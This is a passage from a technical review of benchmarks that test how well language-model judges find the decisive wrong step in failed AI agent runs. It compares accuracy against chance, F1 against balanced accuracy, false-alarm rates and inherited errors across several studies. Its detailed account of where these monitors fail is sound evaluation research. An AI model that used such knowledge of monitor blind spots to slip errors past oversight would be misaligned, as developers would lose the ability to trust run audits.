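Based on the average run lengths, a random guess would find the exact step about 1% of the time and land within five steps of it about 9% of the time. Whole-log reading is therefore roughly eight times as accurate as guessing for the exact step, but only about twice as accurate within five steps. On SWE-bench Pro, it found the labelled step in 2 of 128 runs. It landed within five steps in 4.7% of runs, about as often as a random guess would.

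The step the judge names is on average 52 to 62 steps from the labeled step, depending on the procedure. If the labels and guesses were both placed at random, the average distance in these runs would be about 52 steps. So the judge sometimes finds the exact step, but when it misses, its answer gives the developer almost no help in deciding where to look.

Whole-log reading is the most accurate of the three procedures here, although it was the worst at naming the exact step when Deng and colleagues ran recent models on Who&When. One likely reason is that LongRCA Bench labels every record with its step number, so the judge doesn't have to count. The other two procedures also suffer more from length. Bisection needs eight correct choices in a row to find one step out of 145, so an overall accuracy of 3.4% corresponds to about 65% per choice, where guessing would give 50%. In step-by-step reading,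 false alarms add up. In TravelPlanner, an average of 99 steps come before the labelled one, and a judge that wrongly flags 2% of sound steps reaches the labelled step about 14% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models other than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on LongRCA-Mini, a fixed sample of 40 runs from each source. With whole-log reading, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step in only 17.0% of these runs, though this was more than double the 7.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Kimi K3 found it in 11.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 11.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer was within five steps of the correct one in 34.0% of runs. The sample gives the shorter VitaBench and WebArena runs more weight than the full set does.

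### Blaming the usual suspect

The judge also has to name the responsible role, from teams of two to seven. DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the right one in 26.2% of the runs with whole-log reading, 22.2% step by step and 23.0% with bisection. These rates compare poorly with a rule that always names the role people blamed most often in each source.

| Source | Role blamed most often | Accuracy of the rule | Whole-log reading |
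|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Diagnosis agent | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Diagnosis agent | 47.6% | 61.9% |
| TravelPlanner | Lodging agent | 25.4% | 7.2% |
| VitaBench | Acting agent | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| WebArena Verified | Acting agent | 54.8% | 41.8% |
| All runs | – | 40.3% | 26.2% |

The rule has an unfair advantage because its frequencies come from the same runs it is scored on. A developer would have to estimate them from earlier failures, but a few dozen labelled failures would usually be enough, and the gap is 14 points.

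Much of the gap comes from TravelPlanner. Its teams usually have six roles, so a random guess would be right about one time in six, but whole-log reading is right only one time in fourteen. A judge can fall that far below chance only by consistently blaming roles that the annotators seldom blamed. The LongRCA rules may contribute, since they trace blame back to a faulty instruction and never to a missed check, and a judge with a different idea of responsibility would keep making the same mistake. Weighting the five sources equally reduces TravelPlanner's influence, but the rule still beats whole-log reading, 54.4% to 48.2%.

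### Customer service and coding in TrajErrBench

In a single prompt, Qi and colleagues gave each of seven models the task and the run, told it that the run had failed, and asked for the decisive step. Of the 486 runs in TrajErrBench, 400 come from τ²-Bench (tau-squared-Bench), in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline or shop customer. The other 86 are coding runs from SWE-bench Pro. The last two columns also count an answer as correct if it is up to three steps before the labelled step.

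| Model | τ²-Bench, exact (29 steps) | SWE-bench Pro, exact (120 steps) | τ²-Bench, up to 3 early | SWE-bench Pro, up to 3 early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% | 17.4% | 65.5% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.3% | 12.8% | 56.8% | 17.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.8% | 7.0% | 51.2% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 17.4% | 53.5% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 15.1% | 53.0% | 23.3% |
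| Qwen3-235B | 42.8% | 17.4% | 56.5% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5% | 10.5% | 51.5% | 15.1% |

Every model does much worse on the coding runs than on the service runs, with only 6 to 15 exactly correct answers out of 86. Relative to chance, though, the longer runs are not clearly harder. A guess is right about 3.4% of the time in a run of 29 steps and 0.8% in a run of 120. The models are 12 to 15 times as accurate as guessing on the service runs and 8 to 21 times as accurate on the coding runs.

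The models may also not have received the long runs in full. Qi and colleagues cut each step to 2,048 characters and capped each run at 16,384 tokens. At about four characters per token, an average service run fits under the cap even if every step is at its limit. An average coding run fits only if its steps average less than about 550 characters. Raising the limit per step to 8,192 characters didn't improve direct prompting (24.7% against 26.0%), but longer steps would also reach the cap on the run sooner.

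A judge's accuracy depends at least as much on what else it knows as on the length of the run. Before the annotators started, three of the models proposed a label for each run, using the full run, the exact task specification and the evaluator's account of what had failed, such as the details of the failing tests. GPT-5.4 matched the final label in 55.8% of the coding runs, compared with 10.5% when it had only the run. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 17.4% to 48.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 17.4% to 31.4%. On the service runs, GPT-5.4 matched 53.2% of the labels with the extra information, so its gap between short and long runs disappeared. The figures with extra information are too favourable, because the annotators read the models' proposals before choosing their labels. That is unlikely to account for GPT-5.4's fivefold improvement on the coding runs, however, and run length can't explain it because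 the runs were the same length both times.

The labels also differ in quality. The researchers began with 110 coding runs and dropped 24 in which no two of the three annotators had picked the same step, so the kappa of 0.67 for coding covers only the clearer cases. The 91.9% two-way agreement for coding is on the category of the error in the remaining 86 runs, not on the step.

### Is it the length?

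Qi and colleagues ran the same seven models with the same prompt on two other tests, so seven sets of runs can be ordered by length. AgentDebugBench, a test from 2025, contains failed runs in a simulated household (ALFWorld), on research questions (GAIA) and in an online shop (WebShop).

| Set of runs | Average steps | Exact accuracy, lowest to highest | Average of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
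| Who&When, generated | 9 | 28.6–46.8% | 39.8% |
| AgentDebugBench, GAIA | 29 | 20.4–34.7% | 30.0% |
| TrajErrBench, τ²-Bench | 29 | 41.5–52.5% | 45.7% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 52 | 12.1–27.6% | 18.0% |
| AgentDebugBench, WebShop | 52 | 14.0–32.0% | 22.3% |
| AgentDebugBench, ALFWorld | 60 | 9.0–19.0% | 13.1% |
| TrajErrBench, SWE-bench Pro | 120 | 7.0–17.4% | 14.0% |

Accuracy tends to decrease down the table. But the research runs and the customer-service runs are equally long, and the models' accuracy differs by 16 points between them. Six of the seven models did better on service runs of 29 steps than on Who&When logs of 9 steps. The household runs are half as long as the coding runs, but the models are no more accurate on them. The type of task can clearly affect accuracy as much as a large change in length, and the two effects can't be separated in this table.

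Pooling runs from different sources doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the mix of tasks changes with length. Qi and colleagues also sorted all the runs by length and found that the accuracy of the other methods they tested, including direct prompting, fell from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on long ones. But the long group must consist largely of coding and household runs, while most of the service runs are in the shorter groups. LongRCA Bench has the same problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading the whole log, finds the decisive wrong step in 21.4% of runs of up to 63 steps, 6.2% of runs of 64 to 129 steps and 1.9% of runs of more than 220. VitaBench and WebArena runs average under 60 steps, while runs from each of the other three sources average at least 166, so the shortest group is mostly booking and website tasks. Comparing different benchmarks gives even weaker evidence about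 length. With the same model, the five existing methods that Zhang and colleagues tried found the step in 30.4–36.4% of Who&When logs and 2.8–13.2% of LongRCA runs, and they note that this gap does not isolate the effect of length.

Comparisons within one source are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues split the runs of each source into up to three groups by the amount of text in the log. On TravelPlanner, whole-log reading found the step in 10.1% of the shortest third of the logs, 2.2% of the middle third and 1.3% of the longest. On VitaBench it found the step in 38.9%, 8.3% and 11.1%, with only 36 runs in each group. In both sources, all six methods tested did worse on the longest third than on the shortest. On WebArena the middle third was the easiest, and on SWE-bench Pro accuracy was so low in every group that it could hardly fall further.

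They also grouped the runs by how many steps followed the labelled error, and found no common pattern. On WebArena, the accuracy of whole-log reading fell from 28.6% for errors near the end to 4.5% for errors far from it, while that of bisection rose from 2.0% to 9.1%. Perhaps the judge in bisection tends to pick the first half when it has to choose, which would help with early errors. The number of steps after an error depends on where the error is as well as on the length of the run.

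In Who&When, the generated logs have at most ten steps, so every longer log comes from a single system, Magentic-One. On those logs, Deng and colleagues' method reached 45.8% accuracy for 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% for 33 to 130 steps, probably 11 of 24 logs and 5 of 29. The agent team, question collections and annotators are the same for both groups, so this is some of the cleanest evidence that the decisive step is harder to find in longer runs, although harder questions probably also lead to longer runs.

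In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) split each of five tests into thirds by log size. Claude Opus 4.8's scores fell as size increased on the three tests with the largest logs (medians of 39,000 to 286,000 tokens), but the researchers saw no similar trend on the two with small logs (2,400 and 7,200 tokens). The evidence is thin for two of the large-log tests. One has only 33 runs, and Opus 4.8's first answer was right on three of them. The other scores the type of failure, not the step. The researchers attribute the decline to the judge stopping its reading too soon. The judge opened files with a tool instead of receiving the whole log at once, and on TRAIL, where the median log has 100,000 tokens, it had read about 20,000 when it gave its first answer.

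Rahman and colleagues also report falling accuracy in longer runs on Traverse. Taken together, the results make it likely that length hurts. They don't say how much, or through what. A longer run has more steps to choose from, more text to read, more work between the error and the end, and more mistakes that look like the decisive one. (In the 50 runs that Qi and colleagues annotated in full, the number of local errors grew with length.)

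A controlled test would change one of these at a time. It could start from runs whose decisive step a tester had confirmed by correcting it and rerunning the agents, and then produce several versions of each log:

- the same text cut into twice as many numbered steps, which changes only the number of candidates;
- the same steps with longer tool outputs that have no bearing on the task;
- extra sound work inserted before or after the error;
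- extra slips that the agents repair at once.

The judge would have to receive every version of a run in full, and the label would stay the same by construction. Inserting steps needs care, because an agent that really did the extra work might have noticed the error along the way. The test would also need more runs than most existing tests have. Reliably detecting a drop in accuracy from 30% to 20% takes about 300 runs in each of two separate groups, though comparing versions of the same run would take fewer.

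### What an answer within five steps is worth

Exact accuracy can be too strict on a long run, because the boundaries between steps depend partly on arbitrary details of logging. In the Fort Lauderdale case, the log splits the output with the misread prices across steps 73 to 77, so a judge that answers 74 has found the mistake but gets no credit.

Whole-log reading found the exact step in 7.6% of the runs and came within five steps in another 12.3%. In the other 80% it was more than five steps off, so near misses are not the main reason for the low scores.

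To a person reading the log, the value of a hint depends on how long it takes to check. Let $R$ be the time for reading the whole log, $w$ the time for checking the steps around the hint, and $a$ the chance that the error is among them. If a reader who doesn't find the error there goes back and reads everything, the expected time is

$$E = w + (1-a)\,R$$

The hint saves time only if $a$, the chance that the decisive step is in the window checked, is greater than $w/R$, the time to check that window divided by the time to read the whole run. The LongRCA annotators took 30 to 40 minutes per run, or about 13 seconds per step, so checking the named step and five on either side would take about two and a half minutes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is within five steps 20% of the time, the expected time falls from 35 minutes to about 30.5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which is within five steps 34% of the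 time on the smaller sample, it falls to about 25.5.

This case is optimistic because it assumes that the reader recognises the decisive error on sight. The reader actually has to follow the error through later steps to know that nobody repaired it. If checking a hint takes ten minutes, the judge has to be within five steps of the error at least 29% of the time to save time, and using DeepSeek-V4-Flash would make the work slower.

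If a program repairs runs automatically by restarting the agents from the named step, an answer slightly before the error is still useful, because the agents redo the bad step. An answer even one step after it is useless, because the error is already in the history. Qi and colleagues therefore also count answers as correct if they fall anywhere from three steps early up to the exact step. On that measure, the seven models reach 51–66% on the service runs and 13–26% on the coding runs.

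## Why telling that a run failed looks easier than telling where

Every run in LongRCA Bench and TrajErrBench had failed, so the judges never had to decide whether anything had gone wrong. Traverse, the benchmark of Rahman and colleagues, includes runs with and without mistakes. The judge reads the task and the numbered steps and returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. For localization, the researchers compare that number with the human label on the faulty runs. For detection, they check only whether the same answer is −1.

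Traverse has 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps in total. An agent repairs code in a real repository in 600 runs (SWE-bench), works at a command line in 721 (Terminal-Bench), and analyses biological data in 102 (BixBench). The faulty runs in these groups average 28, 35 and 12 steps, respectively. The table shows the published scores of six judges in percent. The last row is the F1 of a judge that flags every run.

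| Judge | SWE-bench, exact step | SWE-bench, detection F1 | Terminal-Bench, exact step | Terminal-Bench, detection F1 | BixBench, exact step | BixBench, detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 65.1 | 29.9 | 88.1 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1 | 63.7 | 32.2 | 87.8 | 50.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 42.8 | 24.6 | 88.2 | 39.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 69.9 | 32.3 | 87.2 | 63.2 | 80.0 |
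| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 64.9 | 27.7 | 85.2 | 36.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 65.0 | 22.7 | 82.4 | 52.6 | 70.1 |
| Flags every run | – | 67.5 | – | 85.7 | – | 54.3 |

Every judge finds the first mistake in less than a third of the coding runs and less than a third of the command-line runs, while the best detection scores are 69.9% and 88.2%, respectively. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it is much easier to tell that a run went wrong than to tell where. These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true.

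Detecting a failed run looks easier than locating the wrong step partly because of how the two tasks are scored. A judge that names the right step in a faulty run has also flagged the run, so on faulty runs its detection rate can't be lower than its exact step accuracy.

### What the base rate contributes

On SWE-bench, five of the six judges have a lower F1 than the rule that flags every run, and the sixth, GPT-5.5, beats it by 2.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, where three quarters of the runs are faulty, the best judge also beats the rule by 2.4 points. All six clearly beat it only on BixBench.

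F1 is a poor measure here because it leaves out correct runs that the judge rightly passes. *Balanced accuracy* counts them by averaging the share of faulty runs flagged and the share of correct runs passed. A judge that flags every run or no runs scores 50%.

The published precision and recall are enough to calculate balanced accuracy. GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0% of the 306 faulty SWE-bench runs, which is 251. Its precision was 60.9%, so it must have flagged 412 runs in total, 161 of them correct. It therefore passed 133 of the 294 correct runs, or 45%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 64%. The next table repeats the calculation for every judge. Some published percentages are possible only if a few runs were missing for that judge, so the last digit of the results is uncertain.

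| Judge | SWE-bench: faulty runs flagged | Correct runs passed | Balanced accuracy | Terminal-Bench: faulty runs flagged | Correct runs passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 52% | 61% | 97% | 30% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 62% | 66% | 64% | 93% | 42% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 83% | 57% | 92% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 45% | 64% | 98% | 21% | 59% |
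| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 61% | 64% | 92% | 28% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 74% | 46% | 60% | 84% | 38% | 61% |

Rahman and colleagues write that judges detect mistakes far more reliably in command-line runs than in coding runs, with an F1 of about 88% against 70%. But the average difference in balanced accuracy is about two points, and GPT-5.5 is worse on the command-line runs, where it wrongly flags four out of five correct ones.

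They also describe each judge as biased, GPT-5.5 towards raising false alarms and Opus 4.6 towards missing real failures. The table supports this for GPT-5.5 but not for Opus 4.6, which flags 17% of correct coding runs and 51% of correct command-line runs. The two prompts differ in little more than a short description of the setting, so how readily a judge flags a run seems to depend on the material as well as the model.

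A yes-or-no verdict is hard to compare with a choice among some 28 steps, but one can measure how much of the gap between random guessing and a perfect score a judge closes on each task. Judging by the median length of 23 steps, a random guess at where the mistake is in a SWE-bench run is right about 5% of the time. GPT-5.5 closes 18% of the gap between that and 100%, and 27% of the gap between a coin toss and perfect detection. Gemini 3.1 Pro closes 23% and 22%, respectively. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 is further above chance in locating the mistake than in detecting one. By this measure, the two tasks look about equally hard for these judges.

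One experiment in *trajectory-judge* reverses the usual order. The test set has 400 short runs of a customer-support agent, 300 of which contain one planted fault. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, was told to check every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Its F1 was 85.2%, slightly below the score for flagging every run. Yet it named the planted step in 222 of the 300 faulty runs, or 74%. A larger judge, Qwen2.5 14B, flagged 257 of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones, and named the right step in 72%. The two judges located faults about equally well, but only the larger one could tell faulty runs from clean ones, so a judge doesn't have to be good at detecting errors to locate them. The clean runs have only about six steps and the faults are artificial, so the result doesn't carry over to long runs.

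The base rate matters even more in deployment, where most developers hope faulty runs are rare. If 5% of runs contain a mistake, a judge with GPT-5.5's SWE-bench rates would correctly flag 4.1% of all runs and wrongly flag 52%, so only about one alarm in fourteen would be real.

### Newer judges flag almost everything

Shen and colleagues gave the Traverse prompt to newer models. They ran two open coding agents on SWE-bench tasks and collected 107 failed runs and 20 successful ones. The figures below pool both agents.

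| Judge | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 105 of 107 | 18 of 20 | 91% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 105 of 107 | 18 of 20 | 91% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93 of 107 | 10 of 20 | 89% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90 of 107 | 7 of 20 | 88% | 75% |
| OpenAI o3 | 79 of 107 | 6 of 20 | 82% | 72% |
| Flags every run | 107 of 107 | 20 of 20 | 91% | 50% |

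The two newest large judges rank first by F1 and last by balanced accuracy. With only 20 successful runs, the difference between GPT-5.5 and o3 is not meaningful, but the GPT-6 judges differ from both by too much for sampling error to explain.

Some of these flags may mark real errors. A run can pass its tests despite a mistake in one of its steps, and Shen and colleagues chose the successful runs by outcome, without having anyone check each step. But under the prompt, the judge should report only errors that contribute to a wrong outcome, so the correct answer for a successful run is −1.

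How the task is presented may also matter. Claude Opus 5.5 and a software engineer labelled 30 of the failed runs and 10 successful ones as an annotator would, reading plain pages in random order and using the same definition of an error as the judges. Opus 5.5 flagged 19 failed runs and no successful ones, while the engineer flagged 23 failed runs and one successful one. Both had a balanced accuracy of a little over 80% on this small set. Since the definition was the same, either the model or the way it received the runs explains the difference from the judges, but testing one model in one format doesn't show which.

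### A mistake in the run and a failed run

Rahman and colleagues describe detection as the judgment an outcome reward model has to make, which is whether the run succeeded. But they score whether the run contains a labelled mistake, and the two criteria often give different results in their own data. Before assembling Traverse, they sorted a larger collection of 2,518 runs by both criteria. Among the software-engineering runs, 44% of those that solved the task had a labelled mistake, and 50% of those that failed had none.

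A judge that reproduced the human mistake labels perfectly would flag half of the failed software-engineering runs and 44% of the solved ones. Using its flags to predict whether a run failed would give the right answer 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the mix of failed and solved runs, which is hardly better than chance. In the command-line runs, it would flag 57% of the failures and 23% of the successes. A high detection score on Traverse is therefore little evidence that a judge would make a good outcome reward model, at least for coding agents.

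The same figures point to a flaw in the judges' instructions. The annotators marked a step as wrong if it led away from a solution, even if the agent later recovered. The judge, however, is told to look for an error that "directly contributes to a wrong outcome". A judge that follows this wording should answer −1 for a run that reached the right result despite a slip, and the scoring would then count that answer as a miss. Nobody has published how many of the faulty runs in the final benchmark reached the right result. The mismatch could help explain why Opus 4.6 flagged so few faulty coding runs.

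### Length, or the position of the mistake

Rahman and colleagues attribute the low exact scores to the length of the runs, partly because the best exact accuracy falls from 63.2% on the short BixBench runs to 26.8% on SWE-bench. But faulty command-line runs average 35 steps, compared with 28 for faulty coding runs, and all six judges still locate the mistake more often in the command-line runs.

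The preprint gives no data for the second argument, that accuracy also falls with length within each domain. It cites a placeholder, "Extended Data Fig. X", and the accompanying sentence refers to the average distance between answer and label, which grows with the length of a run even for random guesses. The preprint's counts are also inconsistent. It gives the size of the collection as 2,620 runs in one place and 2,518 in another, and it reports 600 software-engineering runs in the benchmark but only 565 in the collection the benchmark was selected from. Later versions may fix these problems, but for now Traverse is evidence of how well judges do on runs of this kind, not of the effect of length.

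The position of the first mistake fits the results better than length does. Its median is step 2.5 in BixBench, step 7 in Terminal-Bench and step 14 in SWE-bench, and the judges' accuracy falls in the same order. Only three benchmarks is limited evidence, but we would expect this pattern from a judge that stops at the first step it flags as suspicious, because it can raise a false alarm at every correct step before the mistake.

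### Eight steps in ten right, and the first error missed

Detection can also be measured on each step instead of the whole run. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to grade every step of a run, which lets us compare how many steps they grade correctly with how often they find the first error. The test has 1,000 runs with 8,509 graded steps, from five models that each attempted the same 200 tasks. The tasks are questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), research questions (GAIA), sequences of tool calls (BFCL) and customer service (τ²-Bench).

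A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. The 0 separates harmless exploration from errors. In the invented travel-spending run, opening the 2024 file would probably get a 0, since the reader never relied on it, and the first −1 would go to the currency note at step 4. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. So the analyst's sum at step 6 also gets −1, although the addition is right.

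Two trained annotators graded each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. They could consult the official solutions and grades drafted by three language models. To check whether the drafts had swayed the annotators, Fan and colleagues had a separate group grade 100 of the runs without the drafts, and these grades matched the original ones on 84% of the steps. The researchers take this as a sign that the drafts mostly made the work easier. The five-point drop from the original annotators' agreement would also be consistent with them copying a modest number of the drafted grades.

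Gemini 3 Flash, allowed to reason before answering, was the best of 20 judges. It graded 81.6% of the steps correctly and got the first error right in 65.8% of the runs, which includes finding no error in runs without one. The step figure needs the same correction as the F1 scores. The published proportions imply that about 63% of all steps are +1, so a judge that approves every step would score about 63%, and eight of the 20 judges did worse. A judge that always answers "no error" would get the first error right only in the error-free runs, which are probably fewer than half, because 528 of the 1,000 runs failed and some of the successful ones also contain errors.

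The rule about dependent steps explains much of the remaining gap. Take a run of $T$ steps that goes wrong at step $m$ and never recovers, and a judge that notices the trouble at step $\hat m$ and marks everything from there on as wrong. The two sets of grades differ only between $m$ and $\hat m$, so

$$\text{share of steps graded correctly} = 1 - \frac{|\hat m - m|}{T}$$

If a 15-step run goes wrong at step 5 and the judge flags the error at step 8, the judge has graded 80% of the steps correctly but still missed the first error. In a 100-step run, it could be 20 steps off and have the same 80% accuracy. Step accuracy is therefore a lenient measure of localization, and it becomes more lenient as runs get longer.

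Fan and colleagues also looked at the longest quarter of the runs in each of the four task collections. Depending on the judge, step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower on these runs than on all runs, and first-error accuracy was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Because the comparison stays within each collection, it is better evidence about length than a comparison between benchmarks. But in three of the four collections, long runs fail more often than short ones. In GAIA, 52 of the 167 failed runs have eight steps or more, compared with only 7 of the 83 successful runs. The longest quarter therefore has a smaller share of error-free runs, which a judge can get right simply by finding no error, and this accounts for some of the drop in first-error accuracy.

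Across the 20 judges, step accuracy correlates strongly with first-error accuracy (0.90) and with accuracy on the final result (0.81). Detection and localization therefore seem to be related abilities. Stronger models are better at both, but the first error is still harder for nearly all of them to locate.

The judges here usually erred by approving too much, whereas GPT-5.5 and the GPT-6 judges flagged too much on the Traverse prompt. The two groups are mostly different models, but they were also given different tasks. A judge that has to grade every step will write many approvals anyway, while a judge asked for the first error may report one even when there is none.

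### False alarms in a judge that reads in order

The formula for a process reward model with a threshold applies to any judge that checks a run from the start and picks the first step it flags as wrong. If the judge flags each sound step with probability $e$, and the wrong step with probability $h$ on reaching it, it correctly picks out an error at step $m$ with probability $h\,(1-e)^{m-1}$.

To flag a faulty run of $T$ steps, it only has to raise an alarm somewhere. Leaving inherited errors aside for the moment, so that the run has a single wrong step,

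$$\Pr(\text{flags the run}) = 1-(1-h)(1-e)^{T-1}$$

and it passes a correct run with probability $(1-e)^T$. False alarms lower the first and third of these probabilities and *raise* the second.

A judge that catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones would be impressive on a single step. But its probability of naming the error is 49% when the error is at step 25, 30% at step 50 and 11% at step 100. The table puts the error in the middle of runs of different lengths, and its last two columns assume equal numbers of faulty and correct runs.

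| Steps in the run | Names the wrong step | Flags the faulty run | Passes a correct run | Detection F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 83% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| 50 | 49% | 93% | 36% | 72% | 64% |
| 100 | 30% | 97% | 13% | 69% | 55% |
| 200 | 11% | over 99% | 2% | 67% | 51% |

At 200 steps this judge flags nearly every run, so its verdict carries almost no information. If the test included only failed runs, the detection rate would rise with length, from 83% to over 99%, while localization accuracy fell sharply. If half the runs were correct and the judge flagged every faulty one, F1 still couldn't fall below 67%. This may be why Rahman and colleagues found that detection, unlike localization, does not get harder on longer runs.

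To do well on long runs, the judge would have to flag sound steps very rarely. If it catches 80% of wrong steps, it can flag at most about one sound step in 210 and still locate an error at step 100 half of the time. Making it more cautious about flagging steps would lower $e$, but usually $h$ too.

The derivation assumes that false alarms are independent from step to step. They probably cluster, because some runs are confusing throughout. Suppose the judge never raises a false alarm in half of the runs and flags 4% of sound steps in the other half. The average rate is still 2%, but the judge now passes 51% of correct 100-step runs instead of 13%, and it names an error at step 50 with probability 45% instead of 30%. The figures in the table are therefore pessimistic for a judge with uneven false alarms. The judges in Traverse also see the complete run before they answer, so they could in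 principle compare suspicious steps, which a judge that stops at the first alarm can't do.

### How much of the gap false alarms explain

The Traverse figures allow a rough check. GPT-5.5 found no mistake in 45% of the correct SWE-bench runs, which average 36 steps. If its false alarms were independent, it wrongly flagged about 2.2% of sound steps. The faulty runs average about 17 sound steps before the first mistake, so at this rate GPT-5.5 would reach the mistake without a false alarm about two times in three. It named the labelled step in 21.9% of the faulty runs, so it seems to recognise the mistake in only about a third of the runs where it gets that far.

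Both causes therefore matter for GPT-5.5. In about a third of the faulty runs, it stops too early, at a step the annotators judged correct. In roughly another quarter, it misses the mistake and flags a later problem, such as an inherited error or a failed command. Opus 4.6, by contrast, doesn't report most of the mistakes. Its false-alarm rate on the coding runs is only about 0.5% per step, which is too low for early alarms to explain an exact accuracy of 7.2%.

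The average distance from the label mixes up these cases. For Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench it is 14.3 steps, more than random guessing would be expected to give in runs of 28 steps. This is probably because the calculation treats the answer −1 as a position just before the start of the run, so every missed mistake adds its full distance from the beginning. Rahman and colleagues don't explain how they handled these answers. If so, the average reflects missed mistakes more than mistakes placed at the wrong step.

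### Right about the run, wrong about the step

The Traverse tables can also be used to calculate how often a judge that correctly flags a faulty run also names the labelled step. GPT-5.5 flagged 251 of the faulty SWE-bench runs and named the labelled step in 67 of them, or 27%. For the other judges, the share ranges from 19% to 38% on SWE-bench and from 27% to 34% on Terminal-Bench. On the short BixBench runs, it ranges from 54% to 80%. So when judges correctly flag one of the longer runs, they name a different step from the annotators about two-thirds of the time or more.

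Some of these answers are near misses or defensible alternatives. GPT-5.5 chose a step within three of the label in 149 of the 251 runs, and the annotators didn't always agree with each other. In the other 102 runs, it based its verdict on a step more than three away from the labelled mistake. All 251 verdicts count equally as correct in the detection score.

A judge can even get credit for detecting a fault it had no way of seeing. In *trajectory-judge*, 200 of the planted faults change what the agent does but leave its reply to the customer unchanged, as when it pays a refund without first checking the customer's eligibility. A judge that sees only the request and the reply therefore reads the same text with and without the fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. For 151 of them, the test also included the original clean run, and the judge always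 gave both the same verdict. It was reacting to something in the replies, such as full refunds, which it often flagged even when the agent had acted correctly.

The paper corrects for this by pairing each faulty run with the clean run it came from and subtracting the judge's flag rate on the clean runs from its rate on the faulty ones. The difference is zero on those 200 faults. On faults that spoiled the outcome, the judge's detection rate is 84%, but the difference is 39 percentage points. Pairing is possible only when the tester planted the fault, so natural failures like those in Traverse need a separate set of correct runs, preferably of the same length and on the same tasks.

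Shen and colleagues compared the judges' answers with a measurement instead of a human label. They restarted the agent many times from successive points in its failed run and defined the decisive step as the one where its chance of success fell most. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3 each judged 47 failed runs of one agent. Of these 188 answers, 162 correctly reported a mistake and 7 identified the decisive step. The engineer who read 30 of the runs did little better, with 2 of 23 answers matching the measured step.

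That result is too harsh, because the measured step is itself uncertain. When the researchers simulated their own procedure, it recovered the true decisive step exactly in only 28% of trials and came within three steps in 47%. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, so no judge could have named a single turning point. For such runs, "something went wrong" is a correct and complete answer, and the best answer to "where?" may be a range of steps.

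## How errors spread, get repaired and hide from the judge

A judge that raises no false alarms on correct steps still has to choose among the wrong ones, and a failed run usually has several. In the Fort Lauderdale trip in LongRCA Bench, for example, the lodging agent misread nightly prices as two-night totals. Zhang and colleagues trace the wrong price of $317 through the planning and repeated checks, during which the agents correct the budget for food and activities but leave the lodging total unchanged.

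The mistake is hard to notice. With that price, flights and lodging come to $913, well within the $1,200 budget, so a judge who adds up the figures again will find nothing wrong. The judge has to check the recorded price and know that TravelPlanner lists prices per night. The food budget mistake is easier to find because the log contains a correction that points to it, but the agents had already fixed it.

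### Inherited errors

Rahman and colleagues had a label for every step of their coding and command-line runs, so they could compare steps that follow a sound step with steps that follow a wrong one. The table also shows their figures on recovery and on how failed runs end.

| Measure | Coding runs | Command-line runs |
|---|---|---|
| A step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| A step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
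| Runs with a first mistake that still solve the task | 72% | 19% |
| Failed runs whose last step is labelled correct | 70.7% | 87.6% |

In coding runs, a step is about 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. In command-line runs, it is 11 times as likely. Differences between runs could produce this pattern even if no error caused another. For example, if 12% of the coding runs had 40% of their steps wrong at random and the rest had no wrong steps, the error rate would be 3% after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one, as in the table. But about half of the coding runs contain a labelled mistake, so a small group of error-prone runs can't be the whole explanation.

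Rahman and colleagues also had a language model sort 6,967 mistakes into fresh errors and consequences of earlier ones. They publish the share of fresh errors for each of ten families of mistakes, and weighting these shares by family size gives about 45% overall, so consequences slightly outnumber fresh errors. The share of fresh errors falls as a run goes on, from 58% in the first third to 46% in the middle and 39% in the last. These shares are approximate, since a second model agreed with the first on this distinction with a kappa of 0.64.

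The most visible mistakes are often consequences of earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, make up 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of them are fresh errors. Reasoning mistakes, such as a false belief about the code, are fresh 69% of the time. Reasoning and planning mistakes together account for 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. A judge that looks for failed commands will mostly find the results of an earlier false belief.

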